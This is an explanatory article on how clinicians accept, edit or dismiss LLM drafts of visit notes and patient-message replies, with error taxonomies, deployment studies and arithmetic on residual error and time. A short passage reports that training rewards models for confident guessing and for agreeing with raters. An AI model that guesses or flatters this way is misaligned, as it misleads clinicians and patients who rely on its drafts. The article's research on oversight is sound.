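# Clinician oversight of language model outputs in healthcare: accepting, refining or dismissing AI drafts

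## What clinician review of AI drafts is and what it has to achieve

In clinician review of AI drafts, a doctor, nurse or other health professional reads text written by a large language model (LLM) and decides whether to accept it as it stands, refine it by editing, or dismiss it. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an input. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages, notes of consultations, discharge documents and advice on diagnosis. In most of these uses, the draft has no effect until a clinician accepts or refines it.

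About 30% of US doctors use an ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. The software appeals to doctors because eight hours with patients create about 2.3 hours of paperwork. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter" on what the software produces. How well this review works depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them a busy clinician notices.

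### From prompt to signature

*Introducing*, UTHealth Houston's guide to AI scribes, describes the usual steps in producing a consultation note. The patient consents, the software records the conversation or transcribes it live, and an LLM turns the result into a draft by following a prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies the transcript. A typical prompt contains a template (history, examination, assessment, plan), rules of style, and an instruction not to add anything that isn't in the transcript. The clinician must then read the entire note, correct it, remove anything invented, and attest that it accurately reflects the encounter. Finally, the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and messages, locks the note and preserves an audit trail.

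NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also tells health organisations to make sure that users review and approve outputs before any further action. Besides drafting notes, the products it describes may attach clinical codes, fill in parts of the health record, write referral letters and suggest follow-up tasks, so an error the reviewer misses can affect much more than the note.

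A clinician accepts a draft by signing it unchanged, so the LLM's words enter the record under the clinician's name. A clinician refines a draft by editing it before signing. The edited version becomes the note, and the original wording survives only if the system keeps earlier versions. When a clinician dismisses a draft, it is discarded, and the record holds whatever the clinician writes instead, or nothing if no text was needed.

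Most of the raw material behind an AI-drafted note is not kept. Only the draft and the doctor's edits stay in the medical record, Majid Afshar, a physician at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Times in the article that the Oman Observer reprinted. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for users of its scribe, Dragon Copilot. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days and lets only the clinician see the unedited draft. NHS guidance on records also calls for deleting other stored copies once a record is in its final place. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at the US firm Epstein Becker Green, recommends that hospitals put clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, set a retention policy for drafts, and store system logs and confidence scores separately.

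Privacy and tidiness are decent reasons for all this. But a note that a clinician accepted after two minutes of close reading looks the same as one signed unread. Within weeks, nobody may be able to compare either note with what the patient said.

### Why drafts contain errors

A hallucination is a statement in a draft that its source (the conversation, the record or the medical evidence) does not support. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source that is missing from the draft. Hallucinations and omissions have different causes.

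Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to how developers train and test LLMs. A model first learns to predict text. When nothing in its training data distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, statistical pressure alone will lead it to produce some false ones. Later training doesn't fix this because most tests of LLMs give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune their models for high scores get models that guess.

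*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other accounts alongside this one. In the first, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no LLM can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input, so some hallucination would be permanent and developers would have to manage and disclose it. In the second, raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on human feedback rewards agreement. There is also hopeful evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A scribe that showed such signals could direct the reviewer to the doubtful sentences.

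*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes difficulties particular to medicine. Records are full of missing entries, misspellings and ambiguous abbreviations ("BP" can mean blood pressure or biopsy), and guidelines change after a model's training has ended. The paper also stresses that LLMs often express wrong information with as much certainty as right information. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on hesitant wording to spot errors.

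A summary has to leave things out, and an omission is a wrong choice about what to leave out. In the largest study of this problem, which the next paragraphs describe, the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about what a note should include, so omissions are less clearly defined than hallucinations.

### The Asgari taxonomy and its error rates

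In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly varying the prompt or the workflow, which produced 450 pairs of transcript and note. The consultations came largely from a public set of mock primary care visits. The LLM was GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since superseded. For each pair, two doctors checked every sentence of the note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

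The taxonomy divides hallucinations by what the model did, and omissions by the part of the consultation that went missing.

| Error | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note contains something nobody mentioned | An urgent referral to the emergency department | 43% of hallucinations |
| Negation | The note denies a relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who reported tiredness and feeling hot | 30% of hallucinations |
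| Contextual | The note mixes up separate topics | A cough of over three weeks and a later breathlessness, both dated to two weeks ago | 17% of hallucinations |
| Causality | The note supplies a cause that the clinician did not give | Chest pain "possibly stress related" | 10% of hallucinations |
| Current issues | Details of the present complaint are missing | A racing heart, which pointed away from a cardiac diagnosis | 55% of major omissions |
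| Background history | Past illness, medication, allergies, family or social history is missing | Two packs of cigarettes a day, in a patient with chest pain | 35% of major omissions |
| Information and plan | Explanations or instructions are missing | Advice to call straight back if a pregnancy test is positive | 10% of major omissions |

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%, and rated 84 of them (44%) major. They found omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, and rated 286 of them (16.7%) major.

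The first percentage is a share of the sentences in the notes, and the second is a share of the sentences in transcripts almost four times as long, so the two are easy to misread. Each note had an average of 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Major omissions therefore outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, even though, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, any single hallucination was much more likely to be major than any single omission. The 3.45% omission rate probably understates the loss of relevant facts, because the transcript sentences it is based on include greetings and small talk.

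Error rates also varied widely between prompts, which the pooled rates don't show. One revision added instructions to record every important negative finding and to write "unknown" when the transcript left the status of a problem unclear, among other changes. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A hospital that buys an AI scribe is buying both a model and a prompt, and a change to either can change the error rate.

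AI drafts should be compared with the notes clinicians write, which are also imperfect. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, those notes contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the LLM's.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an ambient scribe, when they wrote the paper, and the senior clinicians who settled disagreements were on the company's internal team. The numbers are still worth considering, since the paper gives its prompts and the transcripts are public, but these ties are a reason to look at other estimates, most of which are higher. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47%, the Asgari figure, to 61.6%. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Kim and colleagues, for instance, count any misleading medical content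 as a hallucination, whether or not there is a source document to compare it with.

### The case for review

The simplest and best argument for having the clinician review an AI-drafted consultation note is that the clinician was in the room. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, describes the reviewer as someone who "presumably knows the patient" and the surrounding health system, and who can judge whether a tool is safe to use at that moment. Regulators and hospital committees don't have that knowledge.

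A clinician can also go back to the source by asking the patient again, opening the laboratory result, or reading the transcript while it still exists. Software can make this easier. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that shows each AI-written section beside charts of the patient's data over time, so the physician sees the evidence for a claim while editing it. The paper reports a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases.

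Clinician review also provides accountability, because a regulator or a court can hold a licensed clinician responsible for what the record contains. The Medical Protection Society, which indemnifies doctors and dentists, gives the rationale for sign-off in *News and views* (2025) as "professional judgement, context, and accountability". In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, a study of online discussions among clinicians, one contributor warned that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility".

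These arguments do not hold equally for every kind of draft. A ward doctor who signs the summary of a three-week admission may have met the patient that morning, while a physician who approves an AI's advice remotely may know only what is on the screen. Both are accountable for errors in what they approve, but the remote physician may be less able to notice them.

### The objection from reviewer burden

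Review protects patients only if clinicians read every draft thoroughly, and critics doubt that they will. AHRQ observes that review assumes effective and consistent reviewers, an assumption that "does not always hold true". *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems, although US, European and World Health Organization bodies all recommend such review. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) goes further and describes the oversight as mostly symbolic, because clinicians work under constraints that prevent real scrutiny. A contributor to the online discussions wrote that "proofreading is disincentivized in any model which rewards productivity".

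Disagreeing with an AI tool can create extra work and legal risk for clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and, if the tool proves right, facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Dismissing diagnostic advice can therefore be much more burdensome than dismissing a clumsy draft note, which takes only a few minutes of typing, and clinicians will probably do it less readily than their own judgement warrants.

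Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence. Researchers have tested for it by planting errors in diagnostic advice. AHRQ links it to time pressure and heavy workload, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy the software. The agency distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that is usually right. For example, a clinician who has read two hundred error-free drafts will probably read the next one faster.

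Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. A reader can catch a false statement when it conflicts with what they remember or with another line of the note. To catch an omission, they have to recall the missing fact unprompted or look for it in the source, because the remaining text may be accurate and read well. The doctors in the Asgari study found omissions by working through the transcript sentence by sentence, with software that highlighted the closest match in the note. A clinician between appointments reads only the note. Checking for omissions as the study did would mean reading about 110 more sentences, which would use up much of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

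Clinicians may not be able to make up for this from memory either. People retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, and AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall less about their patients. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* also warns of skill decay, notes that physicians do not reliably catch all transcription errors, and suggests having the physician write the note and the LLM check it. That would keep the clinician's reasoning in the process but give up most of the saving in writing time.

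Review can still be worthwhile, but its value depends on the conditions clinicians work under. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

### How much error remains

Simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to accomplish. Let *e* be the error rate of the drafts, *d* the catch rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer removes or corrects), and *n* the rate of new errors that the reviewer introduces. Then

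residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + *n*

Suppose, for illustration, that 7% of drafts contain an error, and that reviewers catch one third of these errors and add none. Of 1,000 drafts, 70 would contain an error before review, and about 47 (4.7%) would still contain it after a clinician signed them. To bring the rate down to 1%, reviewers would have to catch six of every seven errors.

People tend to forget the last term, *n*, but review improves the text only when *n* is smaller than *e* × *d*, which is about 2.3% in this example. A clinician who mistypes a dose while tidying the prose adds to *n*.

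The formula treats *e* and *d* as independent, but complacency suggests they are not. If a better model halved the error rate to 3.5% and reviewers still caught one third of errors, the residual error would fall to 2.3%. If reviewers relaxed and caught only one sixth, it would be 2.9%. Patients would still be better off, but by less than a hospital would expect from the vendor's figures.

A single catch rate can also hide omissions. If reviewers caught half of the 84 major hallucinations and a tenth of the 286 major omissions in the Asgari notes (again, invented rates), about 299 of the 370 major errors would remain. A study that counted only hallucinations would report a catch rate of 50%, but the rate for both kinds of major error together would be 19%.

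Deciding whether to use drafts at all also requires comparing the error rate after review with that of clinicians who write unaided. Reviewed drafts can still contain more errors. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians rated edited LLM summaries as containing somewhat more confabulation than edited physician-written ones, though most of it was minor.

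### How much time remains

The time that a draft costs the clinician is

reading time + (share refined × editing time) + (share dismissed × writing time)

and the draft saves time only if this total is less than the time to write the text unaided. Every draft incurs the reading time, including the ones that the clinician goes on to throw away.

As another illustration, suppose that clinicians accept 20% of drafts, refine 50% and dismiss 30%, and that editing a draft takes 60 seconds and writing from scratch takes 120. Editing then adds an average of 30 seconds per draft, and rewriting adds 36. If reading a draft takes 40 seconds, the average total is 106 seconds, which saves 14. If reading takes 60 seconds, the total is 126, which is 6 seconds longer than writing without a draft. Drafts save time on average only if reading takes less than 54 seconds.

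Editing an AI draft can be faster or slower than writing the document from scratch. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians who edited LLM drafts finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote their own, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The physicians who edited drafts took longer on referrals.

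Clinicians can cut reading time more easily than any other term, but it also largely determines the catch rate. In the example, cutting it from 60 seconds to 40 turns the loss into a saving, but some errors that the slower reading would have caught may stay in. The shares of drafts refined and dismissed can also mislead. If clinicians began to refine only 30% of drafts and dismiss only 10%, the average time at 40 seconds of reading would drop to 70 seconds. A hospital would see the same drop whether the drafts had improved or the clinicians had stopped objecting to them.

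## Draft replies to patient messages

In 2023, US hospitals began using LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages. Patients send these messages through a portal, a website or app linked to the EHR, to ask about symptoms, medication, test results and paperwork. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and that answering messages often keeps clinicians working past the end of the day. Epic Systems, a large EHR vendor, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology, describes broad rollouts since then, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems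 have such tools.

A draft reply can be harder to review than a consultation note, because the clinician who answers may be covering for a colleague and may know the patient only from the record. The reply also goes straight to the patient, who may act on a mistake the same day.

### From message to reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how replies are drafted at Stanford Health Care. When a message arrives, the EHR passes it to Epic, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen for its low cost, sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt. The software adds the patient's message, a few facts from the record (such as age, department and allergies) and the last clinic note, and GPT-4 writes the draft. The clinician sees the message and the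 draft together. One button opens the draft, which the clinician can edit or send as it is, and another dismisses it and starts a blank reply.

A draft is usually ready before the clinician opens the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts took an average of 55 seconds to arrive at UC San Diego Health. If no draft is ready within four minutes, the clinician sees the message without one. Stanford's system also skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. About a quarter of the messages that Stanford's clinicians answered had no draft, mostly for these reasons.

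The model works from a small part of the patient's record. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from UCHealth, a health system in Colorado. One patient asked about "knuckle swallow" in the morning. The draft correctly treated this as swelling and linked it to the rheumatoid arthritis in the last clinic note. Another patient described a yellowish discharge from the nose, and the draft mentioned a possible leak of the fluid around the brain. That might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about the clinic's specialty.

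UC San Diego and UCHealth both added a line telling the patient that software had generated some or all of the message and that a named person had edited it. The line appeared by default, so patients would see it even under a draft the clinician had sent unchanged. California law does not require an AI notice on a message that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

### The first deployments

Tai-Seale and colleagues ran the most rigorous of the early studies, at UC San Diego in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer primary care physicians to receive drafts immediately (25) or after three weeks (27), and used 70 colleagues who had not volunteered as a further comparison. From the EHR's click log, they measured read time from opening a message to clicking a reply button, and reply time from that click to sending.

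Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased read time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 41%) and made replies 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Before the pilot, the volunteers' median read time was about 26 seconds and their median reply time about 70 seconds, so the drafts added roughly six seconds of reading and may have saved four seconds of writing. These estimates cover every reply, including those for which the physician ignored the draft, so they measure the effect of making drafts available rather than the time saved when a physician uses one.

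In two published examples, physicians kept part of the draft but replaced the next step it proposed. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the first substantive sentence, which was about the patient's knee, and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. Another draft offered to prescribe a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries about the holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand, but replaced the offer with a question about whether the dose was too high. One participant reported using the drafts most when covering for colleagues, although a draft is harder to check when the physician doesn't know the patient.

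At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023 and compared the time they spent on messages with the five weeks before. Clinicians used the draft for an average of 20% of the replies where one was available, with each clinician weighted equally. Across all replies with a draft available, about one in seven started from it. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists, and was 15% among primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians. The average time to read and answer a message rose by about 12 seconds from more than four minutes, a change well within the range expected by chance.

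At UCHealth, English and colleagues deployed GPT-4 in nine clinics from September 2023 to March 2024, revising the prompt as they went. Staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. UCHealth counted every draft the system produced, while Stanford counted only the messages that clinicians answered, so the gap between UCHealth's 12% and Stanford's 20% may have little to do with the clinicians. Eleven of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly with drafts, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. Only five of those 43 agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may get the more complex messages, and that these are harder for the model.

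Later deployments produced small time savings. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten months of logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports on a pilot in which 323 staff in 13 specialties used 38% of drafts. Support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians saved 3 seconds.

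Clinicians choose when to use a draft, probably for messages that were easy to answer anyway, so comparing replies with and without drafts overstates the benefit of drafts. The New York system also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports an estimate by Mandal and colleagues that reading a draft as well as the message increases reading time by 135%. A saving of 24 seconds on one reply in five averages less than 5 seconds per reply, and reading the unused drafts could easily cancel it.

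### Relief without saved time

Stanford's clinicians reported less mental workload and work exhaustion on average after the pilot, although there was no change in the log. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average workload score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and the average exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale that runs to 4.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing a draft may be less taxing than writing a reply, even when it takes just as long. A clinician starting from a blank reply has to decide what to include, find a tone and put medical reasoning into words the patient will understand. A draft provides a first attempt at all three. One Stanford participant credited the drafts with the "translation" of medical understanding into patient-facing language, a task the participant had never noticed doing. A physician at UC San Diego liked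 being able to make a reply more empathetic without spending time typing the extra text.

Clinicians' sense of time may also differ from what the EHR records. Stanford's respondents expected the drafts to save time and afterwards still believed they did. The EHR log is imperfect too, since it can't distinguish a physician thinking about a message from one who has left it open to answer the phone.

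Some of the relief probably had causes other than the tool. Fewer than half of the participants completed both surveys, the study had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and participants' knowing they were being observed may have improved the scores. A drop of 14 points is also surprisingly large for a tool that most clinicians used for a small minority of their replies. Still, it is plausible that editing is easier than composing, and the study at Sankara Eye Hospital described below supports this. But editing may feel easier partly because the clinician thinks less about the case.

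### Planted errors in a simulated inbox

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. They edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

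Medical Economics lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. Only five physicians flagged this last error.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

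These figures also show that some physicians edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error, but no more than 45% sent the text unedited, so at least 20% changed something and left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as evidence of careful review would have included these replies.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% that it reduced their cognitive workload and 75% that the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

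The simulation was small and had no comparison group answering the same messages without drafts, so it cannot show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. Physicians may also be more careful when answering real patients. However, more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation contained errors. If errors are rarer in practice and physicians become more complacent as drafts become more reliable, the catch rate could be lower than in the simulation.

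Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If clinicians caught a third of these, nearly 5% of replies would still be dangerous after review. This estimate is rough because the catch rate comes from another study that defined errors differently, and newer models may well produce fewer dangerous drafts.

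### How much a clinician would edit

Edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn a draft into the text the clinician sent, usually counted as insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters. Hospitals can calculate it automatically for thousands of messages, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg counts as one edit, while deleting a polite closing sentence may count as sixty.

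Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, developed a measure based on content. Their team at Dartmouth College drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large US hospital system. For each test message, they compared an LLM's draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it. A second LLM took the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Content that appeared only in the clinician's reply counted as an expected addition, and content that appeared only in the draft counted as an expected deletion. The second LLM agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. The score then combines two shares:

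precision = matched content ÷ all content in the draft

recall = matched content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences match. Precision is then 0.2, recall is 0.4 and edit-F1 is about 0.27. The best commercial system in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a specially written prompt, scored about the same, with a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an edit-F1 of 0.26.

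Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, compared with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. In the example, that would take 15 changes, while the clinician using the draft would delete eight sentences and add three, for a total of 11, or 27% fewer. But a clinician who started with a blank reply would only have to write five sentences. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, so the draft may still help, but we can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

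The team also adapted three small open models, which a hospital can run on its own servers. In workshops with primary care clinicians, they had identified eight themes in good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if things get worse. Their training method, TADPOLE, uses software agents based on these themes to create pairs of better and worse replies, then trains the model to favour the better one. Average edit-F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on one set of messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another. The best adapted model reached 0.25, almost level with Gemini.

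The adapted models also changed what the drafts contained. The table shows the share of replies that included each theme.

| Theme | Clinicians | Unadapted models | Models adapted with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Unadapted models gave an assessment where a clinician would often have asked a question first. A missing question, like other omissions, is easy to overlook. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux who reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested changing her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

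Clinicians also differ from one another. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24. The best models therefore predicted a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague did, so many of the expected edits must reflect differences of style or judgement rather than errors. No clinician edited the drafts, so the study didn't measure editing time. Patient Care Online reports that the team plans to do so in future work.

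Drafts from newer models with fuller access to the record may need less editing. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two in-house Mayo Clinic systems that could search the whole EHR and a radiation oncology database. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts and about 70% of the in-house drafts needed no editing. The in-house systems differed from Epic's in both their models and their access to the record, so the study can't separate the two effects. The clinicians agreed least with one another about whether a draft was correct. Cao and colleagues did not measure editing time, and they point out that a draft that seems to need no edits may still need checking against the record.

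### Writing, editing and instructing at Sankara Eye Hospital

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study in India, measured how long doctors took to answer patients' questions. Nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery under three conditions. In Write, the doctor typed an answer into an empty box. In Edit, the doctor directly changed a draft by GPT-4o. In Instruct, the doctor told the model what to change, and the software highlighted the revisions. Three different doctors answered each question, one in each condition. Two other doctors then rated every answer without knowing which condition it came from.

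| | Write | Edit | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings, out of 144 answers | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Letting doctors edit AI drafts cut the average time per answer almost in half, but only because they accepted most drafts unchanged. Drafts they edited took as long as answers written from scratch. Reading and approving an unchanged draft of some 350 characters must have taken about 21 seconds. When doctors wanted a change, giving the model instructions took longer than writing the answer themselves, partly because each answer needed 2.6 instructions on average.

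Answers produced with AI drafts, in the Edit and Instruct conditions, scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers doctors wrote themselves. The doctors' own answers were very short, and some left out important limits. For example, one told a patient who had asked about rest after surgery simply to resume daily activities. Doctors said they worried about forgetting something when writing, and they rated Write as the most mentally and physically demanding condition. For general questions with standard answers, a reviewed draft can therefore be better than what a busy doctor writes unaided.

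Review also removed real errors. A doctor corrected one draft's false claim that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. Another draft included an instruction to fast for six hours, which is appropriate for a general anaesthetic but not for the local one that cataract surgery usually involves. Editing also introduced a few problems. Nine answers in Edit contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation, and the model misapplied instructions five times, for instance by deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third.

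Because the doctors changed the drafts so little, their answers became more alike. Some welcomed this, and one said a hospital would want every surgeon to give the same date for a follow-up visit. Another, though, pointed out that advice about swimming should depend on whether the patient swims in a city pool or a village well. Some of the consistency also came from doctors setting aside their own judgement. One doctor normally told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in a draft's advice to wait one because it was "not completely wrong", even though correcting it would have taken only two keystrokes.

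This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the Dartmouth results. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that clinicians would have to change most of a draft to get the reply they would have written themselves, but the doctors at Sankara left 76% of the drafts in Edit untouched. The tasks differed, since the Sankara questions were general and came without a patient's record. But clinicians also stop editing when a draft seems acceptable, even if it differs from the reply they would have written. By then the draft may have changed their idea of what is acceptable, an effect one of the Sankara doctors described by saying "It changes our mindset."

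### Adoption, editing and time across studies

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, adoption was low and clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. Drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

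A year earlier, Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and also found limited use in practice, and methods that varied too much for easy comparison. In one of the live studies they reviewed, Majid Afshar and colleagues tracked both use and edit distance. Clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. After the team improved the prompt, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use drafts more often. Use reached 35.8% in a follow-up period, when nurses joined the physicians.

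Clinicians in these live pilots seem much more demanding than the physicians in the Biro simulation, who sent up to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The different tasks may explain this. In a live inbox, a clinician who dislikes a draft can ignore it and start from a blank reply, and most do. The simulation asked physicians to review and edit every draft, including those they might have ignored at work. Low adoption may therefore protect patients to some extent, because an unused draft cannot pass on its errors. If better drafts raise adoption, more replies will depend on whether the clinician notices errors in the draft. The deployments at UC San Diego, Stanford and UCHealth did not count the errors in the replies that clinicians sent.

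## Visit notes written by ambient scribes

Researchers have studied ambient scribes more thoroughly than drafted replies. Two randomised trials have measured how the software affects clinicians' time and exhaustion, and several teams have counted the errors in its drafts.

### Where errors enter the note

Errors can enter a visit note through the recording, the transcript, the LLM's draft or the clinician's edits. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how drafts reach the record at Stanford Health Care. Within minutes after the recording ends, Microsoft's DAX Copilot fills in four sections of the note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documents that the clinician has notified the patient and reviewed the text.

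The first errors come from the recording, because a microphone can't pick up a rash or the label on a pill bottle. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of medication histories in which video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

The speech recognition that produces the transcript adds more. Researchers usually measure its accuracy with the word error rate:

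word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words inserted) ÷ words spoken

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, puts the error rate of professional human transcribers at around 6%. The best software now makes fewer errors, but an average over all words is a poor measure of accuracy on the few that matter most. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Systems also mistranscribe or drop "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. Error rates are higher for non-native speakers of English, and higher for Black patients than for white patients.

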